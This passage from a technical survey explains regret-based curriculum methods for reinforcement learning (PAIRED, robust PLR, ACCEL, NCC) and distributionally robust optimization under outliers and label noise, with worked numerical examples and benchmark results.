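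If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.5 and 0.8 and the protagonist's are 0, 0 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the generator walls off the goal, both agents get zero, so the generator also gets zero.

This reward also tends to produce a curriculum that starts easy. When a quick solution earns more than a slow one, the antagonist's return is highest on short mazes, so the generator earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the generator has to make longer ones. An adversary that only minimizes the agent's return gets no reward for keeping levels solvable. Dennis and colleagues tested one that could apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When they removed the limits on those forces, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED kept the task feasible.

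They then tested the maze agents on two hard mazes designed by humans, giving each method 50 attempts per maze. These are the success rates.

| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary that minimizes return | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

### Robust prioritized level replay

A generator that learns by reinforcement learning is slow to adapt, and it turned out that random search could do better. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, started from prioritized level replay (PLR), an earlier method that stores random levels in a buffer and returns to those from which the agent seems to have most to learn. Their robust version works as follows:

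1. Decide at random whether to explore or to replay.
2. To explore, generate a random level and let the agent play it, but do not update the agent. Estimate the regret and store the level if its score is high enough to displace one already in the buffer.
3. To replay, draw a level from the buffer, favoring high scores and levels that the agent hasn't played for a while. Train the agent on it and update its score.

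There is no antagonist, so the regret estimate must come from the agent's own record. One estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, is the highest return the agent has ever had on the level minus the return now predicted by the value function, a network trained alongside the policy. If the agent once earned 0.8 on a maze and the value function predicts 0.3, the estimated regret is 0.5. Another estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than predicted and ignores the times when it did worse.

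The original PLR also trained the agent on the random levels it drew while exploring. Robust PLR discards that experience for a theoretical reason. Suppose a fraction $p$ of training uses the highest-regret levels and the rest uses random ones, and let $B$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. Jiang and colleagues proved that, at equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within $2B(1-p)$ of the lowest achievable. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, this margin is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The margin shrinks to zero only when all the training is on replayed levels. Training on random levels favors policies that do well in unstructured clutter, at the expense of rare, structured mazes.

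The experiments agreed with the theory. After 250 million steps of training, the average return over eight test mazes was 0.6 for robust PLR, 0.5 for the original PLR, 0.4 for domain randomization and 0.2 for PAIRED. Robust PLR had made half as many updates to its policy as the original. When it trained long enough to make as many updates, its average rose to 0.7. Robust PLR also beat the original with half the updates on 20 simulated car-racing tracks copied from Formula One circuits.

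PAIRED performed poorly in this comparison. On the racing tracks, its generator produced layouts that happened to favor the antagonist, the tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist drove poorly even on easy ones. PAIRED's original lead over domain randomization in mazes also depended on the number of walls. Its generator could place up to 50, while the random baseline had only 25. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50, domain randomization did better. The advantage of UED in these mazes therefore seems to come from selecting levels by regret, which doesn't require a trained generator.

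### ACCEL: editing the levels that work

Random search becomes less effective as the space of levels grows. Most random levels are then useless to the agent, and PLR can't build on the good ones it has found. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added one step to robust PLR. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, the paper's algorithm, ACCEL, makes a few small random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the level to the buffer if its estimated regret is high. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms.

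ACCEL assumes that regret changes smoothly, so a level close to a high-regret level probably has high regret too. This is plausible for most edits to a maze, but a single added wall can cut off the goal. The regret estimate then has to filter out these unsolvable levels.

The agents faced a much larger test maze of 51 × 51 squares, where an episode could last more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL agents solved it 53% of the time and PLR agents 25%, while all other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left. Jiang and colleagues had seen robust PLR agents learn to follow the wall on their right. Wall-following explains how training on small mazes could carry over to one so much larger, but it is reliable only when the walls form one connected piece.

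The difference was larger for a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground. With eight terrain parameters to vary, ACCEL reached about 75% of the maximum return, almost three times PLR's result. Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested a version with five parameters, where ACCEL crossed pits in 61% of attempts and stumps in 44%, compared with 20% and 4% for PLR. On terrain extreme in three respects at once, ACCEL succeeded in 12% of attempts and PLR in 1%. Part of the gain came from starting with simple levels, which mattered more for the walker than for the mazes.

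### The minimax-regret guarantee

All three algorithms guarantee that, at equilibrium, the agent can solve every solvable level. This guarantee depends on a proof that the agent's equilibrium policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret.

The guarantee needs conditions on the rewards. Suppose that failing a maze always earns 0 and that solving it earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on speed. A policy that solves every solvable maze has a regret of at most 0.4 on any of them. A policy that fails a solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.6 on that maze, so minimizing the largest regret rules out such a policy. But if the best possible solution to some very long maze earned only 0.1, a policy could give up on that maze with a regret of only 0.1. Dennis and colleagues therefore require the gap between the rewards for success and failure to be wider than the range of rewards within either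 outcome. They also assume that one policy can succeed wherever success is possible.

PAIRED's full guarantee also requires the generator and antagonist to be the best possible joint response to the protagonist. An ordinary Nash equilibrium doesn't ensure this, because the two might still gain by changing together. For example, the generator may avoid long mazes because the antagonist can't solve them, and the antagonist may never learn to solve them because the generator doesn't build any. If the pair isn't the best joint response, the protagonist is only certain to do at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

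For PLR and ACCEL, the proof assumes the adversary can pick the highest-regret level. In practice, it can pick only from levels the search has found, using an estimate of regret. Jiang and colleagues state that they have no proof that training reaches an equilibrium.

The equilibrium may also require the agent to choose randomly among several policies. In the two-point example from Sagawa and colleagues, tossing a coin to choose between the two specialist models gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each point, lower than the compromise model's 0.6. These proofs rely on the minimax theorem, which assumes that such mixtures are available. Gradient training of a single network might not find an equivalent.

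*COvolve* does use a mixture of policies. A language model writes a sequence of policies, and the algorithm tabulates the return of every policy on every level so far. It treats this table as a finite game, solves for the equilibrium, and draws a policy from that mixture at the start of each episode. This method doesn't depend on gradient training converging, but the equilibrium covers only the policies and levels in the table.

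*SPADE* (2026), a recent paper with a proof of this kind, trains a reasoning agent in environments that another model designs. It proves that the agent is optimal on every environment at any pure equilibrium of its regret game. The paper's assumptions imply that one policy can be optimal on all the environments, and the theorem applies only once training has reached such an equilibrium.

### NCC and group DRO

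Monette and colleagues looked for a guarantee that doesn't take equilibrium for granted. Their method, NCC (short for nonconvex-concave), replaces the generator with an explicit list of levels and gives each level a weight. It solves

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{y} \; \; y \cdot s(\pi) + \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_i y_i \log y_i.$$

As before, $y$ holds the weights of the levels and $s(\pi)$ their scores. The new term contains the entropy $H$, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, and $\alpha$ sets how much evenness counts.

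If $s$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is zero, this is the group DRO objective with levels in place of groups. Using regret as the score adds the best return achievable on each level to that level's loss. The size correction of Sagawa and colleagues likewise adds a constant, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, to each group's loss. Neither constant affects how the model learns a given level or group, but either can change which one the adversary picks. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) isolates the choice between loss and regret in a game between teams, where a payoff-minimizing adversary and a regret-maximizing one choose from the same uncertainty set.

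The algorithms differ more than the objectives do, as a comparison of their steps shows.

| Step | Group DRO | NCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Loss on one example from one random group | Scores of all levels on the list |
| Change the weights | $q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}$ | $y_i \leftarrow y_i + \eta_y\,[s_i - \alpha(1 + \log y_i)]$ |
| Make them add up to one | Divide by their sum | Move to the nearest valid set of weights |
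| Update the model | Gradient step scaled by $q_g$ | Reinforcement learning on levels drawn according to $y$ |

The last step has the same effect on average in both methods. Group DRO samples all groups equally often and takes larger gradient steps on the heavily weighted ones, while NCC samples the heavily weighted levels more often. NCC's approach makes sense when every trial takes simulator time, because more of the trials go to the levels that matter most.

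Group DRO updates the weights by multiplication, whereas NCC uses addition. Suppose three levels have equal weights and scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with a step size of 0.1 and $\alpha$ = 0. After one update per level, the multiplicative rule gives weights of 0.322, 0.332 and 0.346, and the additive rule gives 0.300, 0.330 and 0.370. The difference is larger for a level whose weight has fallen to 0.001. If the agent starts to fail there and the score rises to 0.9, one multiplicative step increases the weight by about 9%, to 0.0011, before rescaling. An additive step increases it by 0.09, so a level with little weight can regain it almost at once. Additive steps can also reduce a weight to exactly zero, which multiplicative steps never do.

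### Entropy-regularized weights

The entropy term stops the adversary from putting everything on one level. For a fixed policy, the best weights have a simple formula. Add a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint that the weights sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $y_i$ to zero:

$$s_i - \alpha(\log y_i + 1) - \mu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y_i = e^{s_i/\alpha}\, e^{-1-\mu/\alpha}.$$

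The second factor is the same for every level, so the weights are proportional to $\exp(s_i/\alpha)$:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}.$$

For scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights depend on $\alpha$ as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

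The bottom row is domain randomization over the listed levels, and the top row is group DRO. Between them, the agent minimizes a softened maximum. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, the adversary's best value is

$$\alpha \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{s_i/\alpha}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of levels. It comes to 0.71 at $\alpha$ = 0.2 and 0.57 at $\alpha$ = 1, compared with a maximum score of 0.9 and an average of 0.53. Entropy also equals $\log N$ minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights. NCC is therefore close to DRO with a divergence ball, except that it charges the adversary for moving away from equal weights instead of setting a limit.

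If the losses stay fixed, group DRO produces these same weights during training. After $T$ updates per group, each group's weight is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q T \times \text{loss})$, which is the formula above with $\alpha = 1/(\eta_q T)$. At a step size of 0.1, ten updates correspond to $\alpha = 1$ and fifty to $\alpha = 0.2$. With more updates, group DRO eventually gives the worst group nearly all the weight, whereas NCC's entropy term keeps the weights at those for a chosen $\alpha$.

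### What the convergence theorem assumes

Monette and colleagues proved that NCC reaches a policy at which the gradient of the worst-case objective is as close to zero as the developer likes, provided that the adversary learns much faster than the agent. The proof has several other requirements:

- The list of levels is finite and doesn't change during training. Episodes have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
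- Every level keeps at least a small minimum weight. The slope of the entropy term grows without limit as a weight approaches zero, and the minimum prevents this.
- The score is zero-sum, which rules out learnability.
- The policy is a smooth function of its parameters and always gives every action some chance.

The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be greater than zero. Suppose two levels score 0.50 and 0.51. With $\alpha$ = 0, the best response puts all the weight on the second level, and a tiny change in the policy can move it all to the first. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, the best weights are about 0.49 and 0.51, and they shift only slightly when the scores swap. Because the best weights change gradually, the adversary can keep up with the agent. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the theorem's bound on the number of steps grows without limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for pure group DRO ($\alpha$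 = 0).

Dennis and colleagues guarantee success on every solvable level, but only if training reaches equilibrium. Monette and colleagues prove that training reaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, but an agent that fails all the long mazes could be at such a point. Their guarantee also applies to the best policy found during training, which might not be the last one.

In practice, Monette and colleagues drop most of these requirements. They train the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of the simple gradient estimate in the proof, and they allow any score. Their method can also refresh the list at every step by sampling new levels and keeping the highest-scoring ones. On one benchmark they set $\alpha$ to zero. The theorem therefore motivates the design but doesn't cover the agents that produced the main results.

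### Results on three benchmarks

Monette and colleagues compared NCC with domain randomization, PLR and sampling for learnability (SFL), which trains on the random levels with the highest learnability. NCC kept a list of 4,000 levels. They did ten training runs of each method on each benchmark.

Minigrid, the grid maze, is the only one of the three benchmarks where Monette and colleagues could compute regret exactly. NCC did better than the earlier methods on held-out mazes with 60 walls, but most methods had similar scores, so a harder test is more informative. When they looked only at the solvable levels where each agent did worst, NCC with regret was far ahead of every other method, including NCC with learnability. They suggest this is because regret keeps the game zero-sum.

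XLand-Minigrid is a larger family of grid tasks in which the rules vary as well as the layout. NCC had its biggest lead here, but only when it used learnability as the score. This was also the benchmark where $\alpha$ was zero. An NCC training run took about three and a half hours, compared with more than nine for SFL and just under three for PLR.

In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, returns vary too widely to treat each attempt as a pass or fail. Monette and colleagues extended learnability to such cases by favoring levels where the agent's returns vary a lot and the average return is close to the average over all levels. With this score, NCC and SFL performed about equally well, and both beat the best earlier UED method. The gain thus came mostly from the new score rather than from how NCC sets its weights. We can also learn little from these results about robustness to rare levels,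 since the test levels come from the same distribution as the random training levels.

On XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, learnability was compared with positive value loss, which can be a poor estimate of regret, so the results don't show that learnability is a better score than regret on complex tasks. Where exact regret was available, using it as the score produced the most robust agents.

### Larger level spaces and unstable learners

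Work in 2026 has returned to generators that learn, because random search works poorly in larger environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* considers mazes with a locked door and a key. In most random layouts the agent can walk around the door, so it doesn't need the key. The small fraction of layouts that require the key are the hardest to learn.

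A generator that builds the whole maze in advance gets a single reward at the end, which doesn't show which of its many choices made the maze hard. The paper's method, DEGen, fills in squares only as they come into the agent's view, so the generator can be rewarded for each part of the maze according to what the agent does there. The paper combines DEGen with a new regret estimate, which compares the most promising point in an attempt with what the agent went on to achieve. DEGen matched or beat replay methods in small mazes and did much better in large ones. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' earlier warning that random search might fail in more complex spaces.

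Other methods change what the adversary measures. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters, on the grounds that regret measures what is possible in principle, so choosing levels by regret tends to favor ones that are still too hard for the agent. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) addresses settings where the teacher can observe the student only a limited number of times. The teacher works from a summary of the student's policy, based on the student's behavior in a set of evaluation environments, and adds synthetic examples to its own training data.

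Replay buffers are also used to train language models. In *Frontier Learning* (2026), a level is a generator of reasoning problems, and the model attempts each problem several times. The regret on a problem is zero if every attempt fails, and otherwise one minus the success rate. A problem solved in two of eight attempts has a regret of 0.75. As in PAIRED, regret is the best result minus the average, but here both come from the same model. The buffer favors levels with high average regret and levels that haven't been sampled recently.

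All these methods depend on a learner that can still benefit from the levels it gets. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, trained agents for two billion steps in Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics puzzles. In the most complex setting, PLR kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved and showed little sign of learning. Meanwhile, the network's parameters grew, and its value function became worse at telling good outcomes from bad ones. PLR computes its scores from that value function, so a deteriorating learner can also distort the choice of levels. Group DRO avoids this feedback loop because it measures the loss directly against the labels.

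Obando-Ceron and colleagues then kept the curriculum rules unchanged and stabilized the learner. They capped the size of the network's parameters and trained the value function to predict a distribution over ranges of return instead of a single number. Success rates rose for PLR, SFL and ACCEL. Domain randomization also improved, so at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on how an adversary picks levels. When they extended PLR training to five billion steps in the simplest setting, the ordinary agent's return declined while the stabilized agent's kept improving. The experiments don't establish which of the learner's problems caused the poor results, and they cover only one environment and one learning algorithm.

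## Court records: outliers mistaken for a neglected group

In the Kinetix experiments, PLR kept returning to levels that its agent rarely solved. DRO without group labels can get stuck on hard cases in a similar way. A high loss may come from a neglected group, but it may also come from an outlier, a corrupted or mislabelled example comparable to a maze with no path to the goal.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *DORO* using COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that the news organization ProPublica analyzed in 2016. The task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The training set has 5,049 cases in four overlapping groups: white people, people of other races, men and women. The training algorithms had no access to the group labels.

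There is still good reason to expect DRO to help. If the smallest group makes up 10% of the data, the worst 10% of cases have an average loss at least as high as any group's. That average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10%, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on every group's loss. Chi-square DRO with a suitable radius gives a higher upper bound. But both bounds can be high because of cases that have nothing to do with any group.

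### Three tests on COMPAS

Zhai and colleagues trained a small neural network with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO. On the original data, both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their DRO losses still fell steadily on both training and test data, so the optimization was working, but lowering the DRO loss didn't improve the predictions.

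For the second test, they trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 training cases with the highest loss, and repeated the process with a new model. Five rounds removed 1,000 cases. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became accurate and stable.

In the third test, they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset. ERM got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

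The second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting the hardest fifth of the training set would make almost any method look more stable. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may delete valid cases and leave some outliers in place. ERM gets about 31% of the COMPAS test cases wrong, and many of those errors presumably concern people who really did behave differently than predicted. The deletion removes many such people from the training set along with any clerical errors. The third test doesn't have this weakness, because Zhai and colleagues knew that the flipped labels were wrong.

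### The same data with two explanations

An example from one of their proofs shows why the problem is hard. Suppose there are only two models to choose from. Model 0 has a loss of 0 on 99% of the training cases and 100 on the other 1%. Model 1 has a loss of 5 on every case.

| Measure | Model 0 | Model 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 1 | 5 |
| CVaR at 10% | 10 | 5 |
| CVaR at 10% without the 1% | 0 | 5 |

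For model 0, the worst 10% of cases are the 1% with a loss of 100 and another 9% with a loss of 0, so their average loss is 10. ERM therefore selects model 0, and CVaR selects model 1.

If the 1% are real people, minimizing CVaR leads to a defensible choice, since model 0 fails them completely. If they are corrupted records, model 0 is perfect on every valid case, and minimizing CVaR selects a model that is worse on all of them. The training data are identical in both situations, so no algorithm can distinguish them from these data alone. Either choice has a CVaR 5 higher than necessary in one of the two situations. Choosing by coin toss would give an expected excess of 2.5 in both.

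### Trimming the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO (Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization), assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data is corrupted and that the corrupted cases are the ones with the highest losses. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute their losses.
2. Set aside the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
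3. Compute the DRO loss on the rest and update the model to reduce it.

In one experiment on celebrity photographs, a batch had 400 images, $\epsilon$ was 0.5% and $\alpha$ was 20%. DORO with CVaR thus ignored the two images with the highest losses and trained on roughly the next 80. It can still train on a skipped image in a later step, once that image's loss has fallen.

Formally, DORO minimizes

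$$\min_{P'} \left\{ \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta; P') \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)P' + \epsilon \tilde{P} \right\},$$

where $P'$ is what remains of the training distribution after the removal of some part $\tilde{P}$. The adversary still picks the worst cases, but only after the removal of the fraction $\epsilon$ that hurts most. With $\epsilon$ = 1%, DORO picks model 0 in the example above. This is the right choice if the 1% are corrupted. If they are a real group, DORO has written them off.

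DORO has two guarantees, provided that $\epsilon$ is at least the true share of corrupted data. The first concerns CVaR on the clean data. If the average squared loss there is at most $\sigma^2$, the model that minimizes the DORO loss has a CVaR within about $2\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}/\alpha$ of the best achievable. The two-model construction proves that no method can always get closer than $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}/(2\alpha)$. With the numbers above, $\sigma$ is 10 and the two bounds are 20 and 5, so DORO's guarantee is within a factor of four of the best possible.

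The second guarantee is that the worst group's loss is at most three times the DORO loss or $(3\sigma/\alpha)\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}$, whichever is larger. This bound is weak for small groups. If all we know is that losses lie between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ may be as high as 1. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, the bound then falls below 1 only if fewer than about one case in 900 is corrupted.

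### Results on photographs and comments

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on CelebA and on CivilComments, the collection of online comments, with 16 overlapping groups in each. For every method, they used group labels in the validation set to choose the settings and when to stop training. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
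| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square DRO with DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

DORO raised worst-group accuracy in all four comparisons, but most of the worst-group figures have a margin of error of two to four points, so only the gain for CVaR on CelebA is clear. On that dataset, CVaR without DORO's trimming helped the worst group only at a harsh setting, $\alpha$ = 10%. At 20%, its average accuracy was 95.5%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 49.9%. With trimming, the milder 20% setting helped the worst group.

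Adding DORO to CVaR also made training steadier, though still less steady than with ERM. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across training epochs on CelebA was 21.5 points with CVaR alone, 16.8 with DORO added, and 8.6 with ERM.

The best value of $\epsilon$ on CelebA was 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues conjecture is about the share of bad labels in the dataset. This is close to the share of the smallest group, blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training photographs. At $\epsilon$ = 1%, DORO could ignore all of them. Worst-group accuracy fell when $\epsilon$ was too large, as we would expect if DORO had begun to ignore examples from the groups it was meant to protect.

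DORO's advantage also disappears without group labels for validation. When Zhai and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of DORO with CVaR fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, slightly below ERM's 45.8%. Choosing by the lowest CVaR gave 39.8%, and choosing by the lowest DORO loss gave 41.3%.

### Worst-case error without groups

Part of the explanation is a theorem from *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018). It concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The uncertainty set is a divergence ball.

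With only two possible losses, the adversary can only raise the error by moving weight from right answers to wrong ones. All wrong answers have the same loss, so it doesn't matter which of them get the weight. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate, and rises with it until it reaches 100%. For CVaR, an error rate $e$ gives a worst-case error of $\min(e/\alpha, 1)$. As long as the worst-case error stays below 100%, the model that minimizes it also minimizes ordinary error, which is ERM's objective.

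Suppose there are 1,000 cases, of which 100 belong to a minority. One model makes 40 errors, all in the minority. Another makes 50 errors, spread evenly, so its error rate is 5% in every group. At $\alpha$ = 10%, the first model has a worst-case error of 40% and the second 50%, so selecting by CVaR favors the first, even though it gets 40% of the minority wrong. Group DRO would compare the models' worst group error rates, 40% and 5%, and select the second. Zhai and colleagues conclude that without some knowledge of the groups, no rule for selecting a model during validation can be provably better than choosing the highest average accuracy.

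Training uses a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, such as cross-entropy, because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. The substitute also measures how confident a wrong answer is. Hu and colleagues proved that even with such a substitute, DRO still leads to the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

With limited data and models, they proved that every solution of DRO is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss. Their theorem covers models with a single output number, as in two-class problems. The adversary gives more weight to examples with higher losses, so at the solution each example's weight is some increasing function $h$ of its loss. The weighted gradient is then also the gradient of an unweighted sum:

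$$\sum_i h(\ell_i)\,\nabla \ell_i = \nabla \sum_i H(\ell_i), \qquad H' = h.$$

For the entropy-regularized weights from the maze methods with $\alpha = 1$, $h(\ell) = e^{\ell}$. The usual loss for two-class problems is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is negative for a wrong answer and further from zero the more confident the model is. Applying $h$ to this loss gives the steeper loss $1 + e^{-m}$. Suppose one example has a mildly wrong answer, with $m = -1$, and another has a very confident wrong answer, with $m = -5$. A mislabelled example produces the second kind of error when the model confidently predicts its true class. Under the usual loss, the gradient with respect to $m$ is 1.4 times as large for the confident error as for the mild one, while under the steeper loss it is 55 times as large.

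These theorems explain why gains from DRO without groups are unreliable and come with so much sensitivity to outliers. Gains are still possible, since a steeper loss can lead a limited model to a different classifier. On CelebA, CVaR beat ERM by 12 points in the worst group.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is a structured uncertainty set, which lets the adversary reweight only whole groups, as in the later group DRO. For a small chi-square ball, the worst-case error is then the ordinary error plus a multiple of the standard deviation of error across groups, so it depends on which groups the errors fall in. They compared this method with ERM and unstructured DRO using linear models on eight datasets, four of which they grouped in two ways, for 12 comparisons in total. Unstructured DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all 12 and a higher worst-case error over the groups in nine. Structured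 DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11. On a dataset of letters, it reduced this error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

Groups don't protect against wrong labels, though. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the labels are wrong. At that rate, about 1,050 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird". If the groups are built from the noisy labels, the waterbirds-on-land group consists mostly of these mislabeled landbirds, because there are only 56 real waterbirds on land.

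### Outliers with low losses

DORO's trimming assumes that outliers have the highest losses. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, give an example where this is false. The task is to estimate an average, and the loss is the squared distance from the estimate to each data point. There is no distribution shift to guard against, so DORO reduces to minimizing the average loss after trimming.

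Suppose the clean data have 10,000 dimensions and follow a standard normal distribution centered on zero. In so many dimensions, nearly every clean point lies at a distance of about 100 from the center. Now let 10% of the data be outliers, all at a single point that is also 100 from the center. The average of the contaminated data lies 10 units from the center, in the direction of the outliers. Starting from that estimate, the trimming proceeds like this:

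- Each outlier is 90 away, so its loss is 8,100.
- A typical clean point has a loss of about 10,100, because almost all of its distance is in other directions.
- Trimming the highest 10% removes only clean points and keeps every outlier.
- The outliers are now 11.1% of what remains, and the new estimate moves to about 11.1.

Repeating the procedure doesn't help, since the outliers still have the lowest losses. DORO's guarantee still holds but is too loose to be of much use here. It depends on the typical size of the loss, about 10,000, so it allows an excess loss in the thousands when the actual excess is 123. Li and colleagues also point out that the guarantee applies to the exact minimizer of the DORO loss, and that nobody has proved the training algorithm finds it.

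Their own method uses the spread of the data rather than the size of the loss. In the example, the outliers raise the variance along one direction to about 900, compared with 1 in every other direction. A standard algorithm from robust statistics finds the direction with the most variance, reduces the weight of the points furthest out along it, and repeats until few suspicious points remain.

To combine this with DRO, Li and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball, in which the adversary moves the inputs slightly instead of reweighting them. They restrict themselves to linear models with convex losses whose slope never exceeds some limit $\zeta$, such as logistic regression. For these, earlier work had shown that the worst-case loss has a simple form:

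$$\max_{Q:\, W_1(P_0, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w; z)] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(w; z)] + \rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w \rVert.$$

Here $P_0$ is the clean distribution, $w$ the model's parameters and $\rho$ the radius of the ball. A penalty on large parameters has replaced the adversary, leaving only an average over clean data to estimate. At each step, the algorithm uses the variance method to estimate the averages it needs. Li and colleagues proved that the resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times $\sigma\zeta\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\lVert w^*\rVert$, where $\sigma^2$ is now an upper limit on the variance of the clean inputs in any direction and $w^*$ is the best model. This holds even if an attacker inspects the data before deciding which cases to replace. The bound doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, although the amount of data required does.

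An earlier approach put the outliers into the uncertainty set. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) measure the Wasserstein distance between two distributions after discarding the fraction $\epsilon$ of the data that adds most to that distance. They also limit the adversary to distributions with a bounded spread. Their error bound contains the term $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$ for data in $d$ dimensions, which is 10 for $d$ = 10,000 and $\epsilon$ = 1%. They prove that some dependence on dimension is unavoidable in their general setting, where the training inputs may also have moved slightly, and that it shrinks when the loss depends on only a few features. Li and colleagues object that the method approaches something close to CVaR, which emphasizes high losses, as the radius goes to zero, and they consider the method better suited to outliers that appear after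 training. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also deals with contamination after training, and makes the worst case tractable when losses have no upper limit.

None of this shows whether an unusual 10% of the data is a mistake or a minority group. If the cluster in the example were a real group, the variance method would still remove it. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the clean data have limited variance in every direction, but that assumption may not hold when the data include a neglected group.

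### Evidence other than the loss

Developers keep using the loss because it carries some information about which examples belong to a minority group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) found that the smaller the set of highest-loss examples, the larger the share of minority examples in it. Label noise weakens this signal. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) examined methods that train one classifier and then retrain on the examples it got wrong. As noise increased, the first classifier still picked out the real minority examples, but mislabelled majority examples outnumbered them.

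Even a first classifier that resists noise can still put mislabelled examples into the retraining set. When it has learned the right answer for such an example, its prediction doesn't match the label, so the example counts as an error. This happens more reliably as the classifier improves.

The confusion is also a security problem. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, 2025) tested training data in which an attacker had planted poisoned examples. In one case, a method that amplifies suspected minority examples raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Defenses against poisoning use similar signals to decide what to delete, so they make the opposite mistake and delete minority examples along with the poison. In one test, this lowered group robustness from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method didn't resolve the conflict. The paper also proves, under some assumptions,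 that one standard way of finding minority examples cannot separate them from poison.

How an example's loss changes during training may also help distinguish minority examples from mislabelled ones. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that the loss is consistently high on minority examples but erratic on mislabelled ones. In its experiments on small photographs with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong, giving extra weight to high-loss examples worked better than giving it to random ones. This result supports the argument only indirectly, and the COMPAS results show that wrong labels can dominate the highest losses.

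*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* instead compares each example with a reference for its class, and gives less weight to mislabelled examples and to those that fit the spurious correlation too well. When the labels were noisy, this method did better than a competing method designed for label noise.

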